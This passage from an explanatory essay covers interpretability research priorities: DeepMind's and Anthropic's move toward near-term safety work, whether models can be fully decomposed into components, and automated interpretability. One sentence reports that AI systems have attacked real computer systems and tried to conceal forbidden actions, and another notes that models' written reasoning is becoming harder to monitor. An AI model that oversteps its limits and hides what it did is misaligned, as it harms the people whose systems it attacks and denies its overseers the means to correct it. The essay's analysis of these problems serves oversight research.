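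Some people criticized the change. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that judging interpretability by practical results rewards methods that beat a simple baseline, even if they don't help anyone understand the model. One commenter on the DeepMind essay thought that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. Another, a longtime critic of the field, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

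A year later, Anthropic announced a similar shift. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

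Several of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from what the models do write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" during such incidents, and they can't wait for a complete decomposition.

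These are good reasons to work on other things first, but they don't imply that decomposition is impossible. DeepMind's disappointment is more direct evidence about whether decomposition will work. The shift also affects what the new tools can explain. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which uses a single matrix at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. It can reveal an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, but someone would still have to explain how the model took that step. Amodei has hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that real MRI scans show which brain areas are active without tracing a thought neuron by neuron.

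One of the optimists' two main replies is that circuits are getting simpler. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the name-choosing circuit of 2022, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, to circuits in weight-sparse models that do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The author hopes to progress from such models to a readable GPT-1, and to learn from that how to build a readable GPT-2. But even for the sparse models, the published circuits aren't a fair sample, since the author admits that neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

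The other reply is that AI systems could do most of the work. One supporter of ambitious research thinks an approach should count as promising if it could yield results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. In the November 2026 post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. Goodfire's agents have already described more individual neurons than any human team could.

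Automation could deal with the number of parts, the obstacle that Hendrycks and Hiscott stress most. It would also let researchers choose abilities to study at random, including unpromising ones, which would give the argument from a sample the fair sample it lacks. But an AI system might fill gaps in its explanations with plausible mental labels, as people do, and repeat the mistake millions of times. Researchers would have to check the explanations by replacing many parts at once with their explanations and testing whether the model still works.
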